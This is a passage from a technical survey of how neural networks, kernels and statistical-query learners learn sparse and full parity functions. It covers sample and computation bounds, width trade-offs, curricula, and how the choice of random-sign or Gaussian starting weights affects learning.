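where b̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of b on S. The first term is the same for every target. If b̂(S) is at most τ in size, E[a] is a valid answer and contains no information about S.

The function b lies between −1 and 1, so its squared coefficients add up to at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ² of them can exceed τ in size, and one query therefore detects fewer than 1/τ² of the C(n,k) targets. Until some query detects the target, the answers don't depend on S, so neither does the learner's next question. Detecting every target therefore takes a number of queries q of at least

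q ≥ C(n,k)·τ².

For n = 100, k = 10 and τ = 0.001, a query detects fewer than a million of the 1.73 × 10^13 parities, so the learner needs more than 17 million queries. With far fewer queries, it outputs the same predictor for nearly every target. By Bessel's inequality again, that predictor has almost no correlation with most of those targets.

A simple method comes close to the bound when τ is large. The average of y·χ_T(x) is 1 if T = S and 0 otherwise, so a learner with tolerance τ just under 1/2 can test the sets one at a time. This takes at most C(n,k) queries, and the bound requires about a quarter of that.

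The proof for fixed embeddings sums the same coefficients over N features instead of q queries. An SQ learner has more freedom than the designer of an embedding because it can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but this doesn't help until one of the queries detects something.

### When a gradient behaves like a set of queries

Each entry of the population gradient is the average of some function of x and y, so after rescaling it counts as one query. A step that trains the hidden layer of a network with r units uses about r·n queries, so T steps use about T·r·n.

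For fixed k, the number of queries a single unit uses can be within a constant factor of the minimum at its tolerance. With equal starting weights, the unit's first gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant bits by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so the squared tolerance τ² must be of order n^(−(k−1)). The bound then requires on the order of n/k! queries, and the gradient provides n.

In practice the tolerance comes from sampling. A batch of m examples gives an error of about 1/√m, and substituting τ² = 1/m gives

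T·m · r·n ≥ C(n,k).

If every batch is new, T·m is the total number of examples, and the left-hand side is roughly the total computation, since training processes every example with every weight. This computation must be at least of order n^k, so width times the number of examples must be at least of order n^(k−1).

This substitution is only a rule of thumb. The SQ bound assumes an oracle that hides any correlation smaller than τ, whereas sampling errors are random. Abbe and Sandon proved a bound for random errors. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the weights at every step and choose the target at random. For k-parities their bound is

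accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ)·(1/m + 1/C(n,k))^(1/4).

The junk flow J is the total distance that the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random. With n = 100, k = 10, exact gradients and J/σ = 10, the accuracy is at most 50.5%. If the network's size, the number of steps, the learning rate and 1/σ all grow polynomially with n, training on full gradients can learn random k-parities only when k stays constant.

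For constant k, it is easy to design a network that learns k-parities. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) suggests giving each of the C(n,k) products its own unit in the first layer. That layer is a fixed embedding, so a kernel method can also learn k-parities in polynomial time for constant k, and any difference between it and gradient descent on a neural network has to be in the exponent of the running time.

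### Precise gradients from few examples

The noise bound is trivial when m = 1, because 1/m is then 1. Abbe and Sandon showed that a better proof could not remove this limitation. For any problem that some algorithm can learn from examples in polynomial time, they construct a polynomial-size network that learns it by stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. The network's starting weights depend on the algorithm but not on the target.

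The construction works because the gradient from a single example reveals that example's bits. The network stores them in some of its weights, and the rest of the network acts as a circuit that carries out the algorithm's next step. For parities, the algorithm can be Gaussian elimination, which needs only slightly more than n examples whatever k is. The construction still works if the weights have small errors, of inverse polynomial size, but averaging the gradient over a large batch breaks it by mixing the examples together.

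How large a batch must be depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, round each gradient entry to a multiple of ρ and find two thresholds:

- with batches smaller than 1/(8ρ), a suitable network can still imitate any learning algorithm that uses examples;
- with batches much larger than log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than an SQ learner.

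At a precision of ρ = 2^(−10), the first threshold is 128 examples and the second is a million times log n. The number of +1s in a batch is an integer, so the learner can determine it exactly from a sufficiently precise average, and can recover individual examples from such counts.

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a precision of about 2^(−23), which puts the first threshold near a million examples. Most real training therefore falls in the range where the SQ bound does not hold for every network. However, the networks that escape it are elaborate constructions, and nothing suggests that a standard network trained from random weights behaves like one. For example, the networks of Barak and colleagues tolerated far too much label noise to have been doing Gaussian elimination. According to *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, it is an open question whether ordinary training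 on single examples must obey the SQ scaling.

### Networks and kernels, resource by resource

For k = 2, the rule of thumb is that a network of constant width needs about n examples. According to a survey by Kou and colleagues, earlier proofs achieved this only for networks of infinite or exponential width, while proofs for polynomial width required about n² examples. Glasgow was the first to prove that a narrow network with standard training can learn from about n examples.

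Her theorem guarantees an error of ε only if the string's length n is at least exp((1/ε)^C) bits, for some constant C. Even if C were 1, an error of 10% would require 22,000 bits, and an error of 5% would require 485 million. Kou and colleagues' theorem only requires n to exceed a multiple of the squared logarithm of 1/ε.

Kou and colleagues describe their result as matching the SQ lower bound. Their method uses about n^(k−1) examples and n^k operations, so for fixed k it matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. The match is looser when k grows, because the bound has k! in the denominator, which is about 3.6 million for k = 10, and the width of their network grows exponentially with k.

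Comparing these results with kernels requires an efficient kernel method. One such method uses every k-parity as a feature and takes one gradient step on half the squared loss, starting from w = 0 with step size 1. Its prediction for a new string x is the average of y_i·K(x_i, x) over the m training examples. The kernel K depends only on the number of positions at which the two strings differ, so it can be computed without listing the features.

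Each prediction equals the correct label plus a random error with a standard deviation of about √(C(n,k)/m). For n = 50 and k = 3, the standard deviation is 1/2 with 78,400 examples, and about 2% of the predictions have the wrong sign. This number of examples is within a constant factor of the minimum that kernel methods need under squared loss.

The table shows how the requirements grow with n when k and the target error are fixed. It leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k.

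| Method | Width or features | Examples | Steps | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues (even k) | constant | n^k | n² | n^(k+1) |
| Glasgow (k = 2) | constant | n | constant | n² |
| Kou and colleagues | constant | n^(k−1) | constant | n^k |
| Kernel with all k-parities | n^k | n^k | 1 | n^(k+1), and again for each prediction |
| Testing every set of k bits | none | constant | none | n^k |

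Networks and kernels differ most in the size of the predictor. For n = 50 and k = 3, the kernel has 19,600 features, or equivalently compares each new string with 78,400 stored ones, whereas a trained network needs only a few units. The best network result also requires fewer examples and less training computation, each by a factor of about n.

None of these learners saves more than a constant or logarithmic factor in computation over plain enumeration, which needs far fewer examples. Gradient descent is therefore inefficient for this problem in absolute terms. Its advantage over a kernel is that it produces a small network.

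A network can learn from fewer examples if it uses far more computation. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Suzuki and colleagues in which noisy training learns a k-sparse parity from about n examples for any fixed k, but the network's width and the number of training steps are both exponential in n.

### Trading width for examples

There are intermediate choices between a narrow network with many examples and an exponentially wide one with few. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), each unit starts with nonzero weights on only s random bits. Learning is easier for a unit whose s bits include all of S, because the k relevant bits are among s candidates instead of n. The proof requires about (n/s)^k units so that some of them include S by chance, and the number of examples falls in proportion to s^(k−1) as s decreases.

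With n = 100, k = 3 and s = 10, about one unit in 1,350 reads all three relevant bits. The network must therefore be about a thousand times wider than one whose units read the whole string, but it needs only about a hundredth as many examples. By Kou and colleagues' count, the total is still about n^(k+2) queries, well above the SQ bound.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, by Ryan Singh, Miguel De Llanza and Christopher Buckley, examines how good such a trade can be. It uses effective width, R, because units that compute nearly the same thing add little. R is the number of dimensions a linear space needs to approximate all the hidden units' outputs to a given accuracy.

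The learner is a two-layer network with a smooth activation such as tanh. For each unit and each input bit, an oracle reports the average of the label times the derivative of the unit's output, with an error of up to τ that an adversary chooses. The learner may use any update rule that leaves the hidden weights unchanged when every reported gradient is 0. If the initial effective width is too small, the adversary can report all zeros for each of several targets, so the hidden weights never change.

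The last condition excludes methods that penalize the hidden weights, because the penalty shrinks those weights even when the gradient is 0. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover the training methods of Barak and colleagues or Kou and colleagues.

For parities, the signs of the starting weights don't affect the size of any gradient entry. After replacing every weight by its absolute value, Singh and colleagues find that the required effective width is of order n^(k−1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors. They prove the upper bound with units that each take a pool of s bits as input. If a pool contains the other k − 1 relevant bits, the last one can be identified from the gradient, even when its own weight is 0. About (n/s)^(k−1) pools are therefore enough, whereas the exponent would be k if each unit had to include all of S. With n = 100, k = 3 and s = 10, the network is a hundred times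 wider but needs a hundred times fewer examples, which offsets the extra width. However, they recover S from these gradients with an update rule designed for the purpose, not with ordinary gradient descent.

Substituting τ² = 1/M, where M is the number of examples, gives

R·M ≈ n^(k−1).

This is the rule of thumb with effective width in place of width. It also relies on the assumptions that the hidden layer changes slowly enough for successive gradients to estimate roughly the same average, and that the network gains nothing by combining positive and negative starting weights. Without the second assumption, the proven lower bound is smaller by a factor of n.

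In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, a network of 50,000 units learned a parity of 6 out of 100 bits. This result fits the relation, as the network's width times its number of training examples was at most 10^12, compared with n^(k−1) = 10^10.

The paper's own experiments use k = 3 and strings of 5, 7, 9 and 11 bits. The authors estimate the effective width at every training step and add up the estimates until the network succeeds. Dividing the total by n² gives roughly similar results for all four lengths, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the exponent, because n² grows by a factor of only 4.8 over this range and the estimates are upper bounds on the effective width. At n = 10, increasing the effective width kept shortening the time to fit the training set, but beyond a certain point it stopped shortening the time to generalize. Singh and colleagues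 suspect that the output layer then fits the sample so quickly that it removes the error signal the hidden layer needs.

### Labels that reveal the bits in stages

A parity is hard to learn because a query reveals nothing about it unless the query involves all k bits. Other functions of the same bits can be much easier to learn. *SGD learning on neural networks* measures this difficulty with a quantity called the leap. The function is written as a weighted sum of parities, and the leap is the largest number of new bits that any term introduces when the terms are added in the order that makes this number smallest.

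| Label | Leap | Conjectured training time |
|---|---|---|
| x_1·x_2·x_3 | 3 | n³ |
| x_1 + x_1·x_2·x_3 | 2 | n² |
| x_1 + x_1·x_2 + x_1·x_2·x_3 | 1 | n² |

The paper's conjecture about parities is a special case of a broader conjecture that training takes time of order n^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. Processing one example takes about n operations, so the broader conjecture implies that training needs about n² examples for the first label and about n for each of the other two. For the second label, a network can first learn x_1 from its correlation with the label, and then has only two more bits to find together. The paper proves that training passes through such stages for a class of functions with Gaussian inputs, where the loss plateaus before the network learns each new group of coordinates.

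The lower bounds also depend on the input distribution. Kou and colleagues report that, for learners that can use only correlations with the label, the lower bound is of order n^(k−1) when inputs are strings of ±1 but only n^(k/2) when they are Gaussian.

Hints during training can have the same effect as extra terms in the label. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, a billion-parameter language model had to write sequences in which every second bit is the parity of three earlier bits, one of which the model chooses freely. It trained on 1,024 sequences, each based on a 16-bit input. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning taught it only the output format. When the trainers instead revealed most of each solution and gradually hid more, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations.

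The paper's explanation is that when only the last step is hidden, the model tries both values of the free bit and learns that the parity flips with it. One of the three bits is then known, and finding the other two takes about n examples instead of n². A single experiment with such short sequences can't test these exponents, but it clearly shows that the model fails without hints and succeeds with them.

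### Recent experiments on training cost

The lower bound applies to the total information that training must collect, so improving an optimizer that uses its gradients poorly could still greatly reduce the number of steps. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* tests one such improvement. The gradient of the hidden layer is a matrix with one row per unit, and its singular value decomposition splits it into directions of different strengths. The method keeps the directions but gives them all the same strength, so weak signals move the weights as fast as strong ones.

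The experiments used ReLU networks of 50 or 100 units and batches of 32. The table compares how long the two methods took to reach 95% test accuracy.

| Relevant bits | Epochs, plain | Epochs, equalized | Seconds, plain | Seconds, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400 | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| 3 of 100 | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
| 4 of 50 | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

The savings in time are smaller than those in epochs because the decomposition makes each epoch four to six times slower. An approximate decomposition was faster still, but only when it kept the right number of directions. For 4 out of 50 bits, keeping 30 directions cut the time to 28 seconds, but with 40, training never reached 95%. These runs reused a fixed training sample, so they show a reduction in steps, not in the number of examples.

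In the mean-field study by Göring and colleagues, learning began at 100 to 1,000 examples, far fewer than n^(k−1), which is 42,875 for their n = 35 and k = 4. The network's width explains how so few could be enough. With 512 units, the product of width and examples was between about 51,000 and 512,000, which is consistent with the trade-off. After training, only 9 of the 512 units were strongly correlated with the parity, so most of the width was no longer needed, although it may have helped training find those nine.

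The same study includes the infinitely wide limit of the network, which is a fixed kernel. Its correlation with the parity rises smoothly with the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, a fixed kernel can't reduce the squared loss below 0.98, because there are 52,360 possible parities.

More examples can also slow training down. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or plain fully connected networks) and small transformers on parities of half the bits in a string. These parities are not sparse, so the powers of n for fixed k don't apply to them, but the experiment separates the effect of the number of distinct examples from that of the number of steps. The table gives the transformer's test accuracy for a parity of 9 of 18 bits.

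| Distinct examples | 10,000 steps | Steps in proportion to examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 76% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 55% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 50% | 100% |

At 8,000 examples, both columns use 10,000 steps, so the five-point difference between them shows how much results vary between sets of runs. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer did no better than guessing even on its training set, so it had not yet started to learn, let alone overfit. With 100,000 steps, it learned the parity perfectly.

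Part of the slowdown remained when every example appeared equally often. For 22-bit strings, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples and 77% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. Extra examples can't make the parity harder to identify, so the difficulty must lie in the optimization. Paren suggests that more varied data lower the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, but does not measure it. Training on a tenth of the data for the first 90% of the steps and on all of it afterwards worked best of the three schedules tested.

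The MLP did not slow down in this way. With 10,000 training steps, it reliably learned parities on 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples and on 22-bit strings from 80,000. When some labels were wrong, the transformer lost less accuracy than the MLP, which tended to memorize the errors. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters, and only it used dropout and a weight penalty, both of which discourage memorization.

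## Parities over many bits and the effect of initialization

Training a small network on k-parities takes about n^k operations, which becomes impractical as k grows. When k is close to n, however, there are few possible parities, and a fixed embedding can include all of them. For such k, a network can learn the target from some random starting weights but not from others.

### A gradient that barely depends on the target

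In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10n units. Each target was the parity of a random subset of the n bits, so about half the bits were relevant. Accuracy after a given number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing even after a reasonable training time.

Their explanation applies to any architecture. Let f(x) be the network's output and g_j(x) its derivative with respect to parameter j. For half the squared loss, entry j of the gradient is

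E[(f − y)·g_j] = E[f·g_j] − E[y·g_j].

The first term is the same for every target, and the second is the Fourier coefficient of g_j on S. Bessel's inequality limits these coefficients just as it limits those of fixed features. For M possible parities,

average over targets of the squared length of the target-dependent part ≤ G²/M,

where G² is the average squared length of the vector of derivatives. This bound holds at every setting of the parameters, not only at the start.

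For n = 30 there are 2^30 subsets, so the part of the gradient that depends on S typically has length at most G/32,768. If the learner knows that k = 3, there are only 4,060 possible subsets and the limit is G/64. Ohad Shamir proved in 2016 that the gradient is similarly uninformative when the label is a periodic function of a weighted sum and the inputs come from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian.

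Flat regions of the loss surface can explain the failure without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n bits in tree tensor networks, which combine the bits in pairs along a tree. It proves that there are no minimum-norm spurious local minima. But there is a "halfway" point from which every descending path has order at least n/2, so the loss surface around it is extremely flat when n is large.

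In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network k images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. As in Daniely and Malach's digit experiment, there was no hidden subset to find. When they trained only on the final label, progress slowed as k grew, and for large enough k the network made no progress even over 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough.

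### One fixed target

The bound on the gradient is an average over many targets. If the target is always the parity of all n bits, called the full parity, then M = 1 and the bound is vacuous. SQ bounds have the same limitation, since a learner that knows the target can output it without making any queries. A fixed embedding can include the full parity as one feature.

The case k = n − a is nearly as easy when a is small. There are 19,600 parities of 47 out of 50 bits, the same number as of 3 out of 50. The two problems are equivalent for a learner that may change the labels, because multiplying each label by the product of all the bits turns a parity over S into a parity over the bits outside S.

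Ordinary networks do not exploit this. Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid, in which each square was black with probability 1/2. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. The network fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. *On Symmetry and Initialization for Neural Networks* (Nachum and Yehudayoff, 2019) reports the same result with only 20 bits and one hidden layer. With a larger sample, the network had trouble fitting even the training data.

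For intermediate k, a symmetry argument explains such failures. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the network treats all input positions alike. A network that can learn the parity of the first k bits can therefore learn every k-parity equally well, so the bounds for the whole class apply to that one target. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used this idea to characterize what fully connected networks can learn by noisy gradient descent from independent, symmetric starting weights. These networks can learn a function slightly better than always outputting 0 if and only if the function has a Fourier coefficient of at least inverse polynomial size on some set of O(1) or n − O(1) bits.

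The argument fails for the full parity because reordering the bits leaves it unchanged, and flipping the signs of some inputs at most changes its sign. Rotating the input space also leaves the distribution of Gaussian starting weights unchanged, but a rotation generally moves the inputs off the cube, which changes the input distribution.

Other fixed functions do not have this problem. Abbe and Boix-Adserà consider the sum of all bits modulo 8, with Gaussian noise added to the labels. Flipping an unknown set of input bits turns this one function into a large class, and they prove that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn the function in polynomial time if learning parity with noise is hard. They left the full parity with Gaussian starting weights as an open problem.

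### Failure from Gaussian starting weights

Shoshani and Shamir solved a version of this problem for networks with one hidden layer of r ReLU units. They used the correlation loss, the average of −y·f(x), which is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity. Every parameter starts at a Gaussian value with standard deviation σ. Each step uses the exact population gradient with learning rate η, then adds fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation.

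Their theorem covers every fixed set S above a minimum size, including all n bits. After T steps, the loss is within e^(−k/18) of 0 with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18).

The minimum size is 72 times the logarithm of a polynomial in n, r, σ and T. With n = 2,000, r = 2,001, σ = 1/√n and 1,000 steps, it is about 1,200 bits. Training already fails in experiments with 20 or 30 bits, so the theorem shows that difficulty grows exponentially, but not at what size the difficulty begins.

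As with sparse parities, a unit's gradient depends on the Fourier coefficients of its activity, which is a weighted majority vote. The key step is to show that these coefficients are usually tiny. For equal weights, some of these coefficients are large even on large sets. With n = 101, the coefficient on all the bits is about 0.040 in size. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for Gaussian weights and no bias,

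average over w of the squared coefficient on S < 6·e^(−k/4).

For k = 101, a typical coefficient is therefore at most about 0.000008.

The proof expresses the squared coefficient as an average over two independent strings x and x′. The probability that a random Gaussian w activates the unit on both strings depends only on the angle between them, so it is a power series in ⟨x, x′⟩/n. The proof then multiplies each term by χ_S(x)·χ_S(x′) and averages over the strings. The average of the power j term is proportional to the probability that j random picks from the n positions hit every relevant position an odd number of times and every other position an even number. This is impossible when j < k and very unlikely otherwise.

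The gradient is small for most weights, but training could still drift to one of the exceptions, such as equal weights on the relevant bits. The proof compares training with a modified run that replaces every gradient of norm less than e^(−k/18) with 0. The added noise makes the two runs almost indistinguishable. The modified run is a pure random walk unless it reaches a region with large gradients, and the chance of being in such a region is at most e^(−k/18) at each step.

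The theorem uses the correlation loss because its proof requires the weights to remain nearly symmetric in all directions. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result only for a single ReLU unit. When k is even and at least 4, some weights give such a unit a loss of at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but its loss during training stays exponentially close to 1. They leave open the cases of squared loss with a full hidden layer and of training on individual examples.

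### Success from random signs

If the hidden weights start as random signs, gradient descent can learn the full parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, base their proof on an identity. For any two strings of signs w and x,

∏ w_i·x_i = (−1)^((n − ⟨w, x⟩)/2).

The full parity of x therefore equals the product of the unit's weights times a zigzag function of its weighted sum, so the sum that every unit already computes is enough to determine the parity once the weights are known.

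Suppose the output weights start at 0 and only they are trained, using the correlation loss. The first step moves a unit's output weight in proportion to

E[y·σ(⟨w, x⟩ + b)] = Δ·∏ w_i,

where σ(·) is the activation function and Δ is the same for every unit with the same bias. With suitable biases, Δ is of order 1/√n. For n = 50 and no bias, it is about 0.057 in size. After the step, the average output over the random choice of w is proportional to Δ²·χ_S(x), which has the correct sign on every string. The network only needs enough units for its actual output to stay close to this average. A width of order n⁴ is enough for ReLU units, and n² is enough if the ReLU is capped at 5.

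Abbe and colleagues extend the result to almost-full parities, in which k = n − a for a fixed a. The network's width is then of order n^(4 + 2⌈a/2⌉), where ⌈a/2⌉ is a/2 rounded up. The hidden layer never changes in this proof, so the network is a linear predictor over fixed random features and has no advantage over fixed embeddings. Using the roughly n^a possible parities as features would also work.

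A second theorem shows that a network with both layers trained on the hinge loss, one example at a time, reaches any required error on the full parity in polynomial time under any input distribution. The result builds on work by Nachum and Yehudayoff, who chose the starting weights by hand. In their network of 4n + 2 hidden units, each unit has the same weight, 1 or −1, on every bit, and the biases are evenly spaced. The hidden layer's output therefore depends only on how many bits are 1, so the layer maps the 2^n strings to n + 1 points. With these starting weights, the network learns any function of that count, including the full parity, from a number of examples proportional to n. Random signs have a similar effect without each unit being designed for the target.

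### How much noise the signs tolerate

To find where learning stops, Abbe and colleagues add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each starting sign. The theorem for the hinge loss still holds if σ is at most a small constant divided by n. But once σ reaches some constant σ₀, noisy gradient descent on the correlation loss beats guessing on the full parity by at most an exponentially small amount. For purely Gaussian weights, they prove the same for every parity over at least half the bits. The network's width and the number of steps can be anything less than exponential in n. Unlike the theorem of Shoshani and Shamir, this one limits accuracy directly, and the noise added during training can be much smaller than the starting weights.

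Their proof uses gradient alignment, which is the average, over random starting weights, of the squared distance between the gradient for the true labels and the gradient for random labels. Because it averages over networks with the target fixed, it can be small even when only one target is possible. The bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead averages over targets for a fixed network. Abbe and Sandon had suggested a related measure in 2018, the average squared correlation between a fixed target and the output of a random network.

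If the alignment is at most ε at the start, and remains so when Gaussian noise shifts the starting weights, then

accuracy after T steps ≤ 1/2 + T·√ε/(2τ),

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each gradient. With 1,000 steps, τ = 0.01 and ε = 10^(−14), the accuracy is at most 50.5%. The theorem allows any input distribution and any network with a linear output layer, but only the correlation loss. For the hinge loss, Abbe and colleagues calculated the alignment of a single ReLU unit for n up to 40. It seemed to fall like a power of n for random signs and faster than any power for Gaussian weights.

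The main experiments used ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units, trained on the hinge loss in batches of 64. With n = 50, networks whose weights were initialized to signs learned the full parity, and accuracy fell as σ increased. They still learned something at σ = 0.1 and 0.2, but learning at the same σ became harder when n rose to 100, 150 and 200.

The theorems do not cover values of σ between order 1/n and a constant, but a cosine unit gives a rough idea of what happens there. If its weights are π/2 times the noisy signs, its correlation with the full parity is typically about e^(−π²σ²n/8). With n = 50, this is about one half at σ = 0.1, less than one tenth at σ = 0.2 and less than 0.0001 at σ = 0.4. The formula suggests that the signal remains substantial until σ reaches about 1/√n. This is not a proof for ReLU networks, but it fits the pattern in the experiments.

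Networks also failed to learn when the starting weights came from −2, −1, 1 and 2 instead of only −1 and 1, because the weighted sum then no longer determines the parity. They also failed when a fifth or more of the weights started at 0. A unit with a zero weight on any bit has no correlation with the full parity, and with a fifth of the weights at 0, only about one unit in 70,000 has nonzero weights on all 50 bits.

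### Consequences for proofs about sparse parities

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different starting weights. A unit whose weight vector consists of signs has a correlation of order 1/√n with the full parity. Such vectors are a tiny set of directions, and in a typical Gaussian direction the correlation is exponentially small. The table shows how the outcome depends on k for networks that start with independent random weights and train on uniform inputs.

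| Parity size | Possible targets | Start from random signs | Start from Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| k fixed | about n^k | learns | learns in experiments, with a proof for k = 2 |
| k = n/2 | exponentially many | fails | fails |
| k = n − a, a fixed | about n^a | learns | fails |
| k = n | 1 | learns | fails |

Several proofs for sparse parities, including those of Barak and colleagues and Kou and colleagues, also start from random signs, but their success does not have the same explanation. When k is small, the signs do not identify S, because a unit's weighted sum mixes the relevant bits with all the others. The learner still has to find S among C(n,k) possibilities. In experiments by Abbe and colleagues on parities of 3 and 5 out of 50 bits, accuracy did not differ significantly between networks initialized with signs, noisy signs and Gaussian weights.

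The choice between sign and Gaussian weights matters more as k grows, because in the weighted-vote approximation a relevant bit's first gradient depends on the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. With signs, this product always has size 1. With standard Gaussian weights, its square also averages 1, but its typical size (geometric mean) is about 0.53^(k−1), which is 0.28 for k = 3 and 0.003 for k = 10. The signal therefore becomes concentrated in a smaller share of the units as k grows. For small fixed k, a moderately wider network can compensate, and signs mainly make the gradients easier to calculate. When k grows with n, a proof that starts from signs may not carry over to Gaussian weights.
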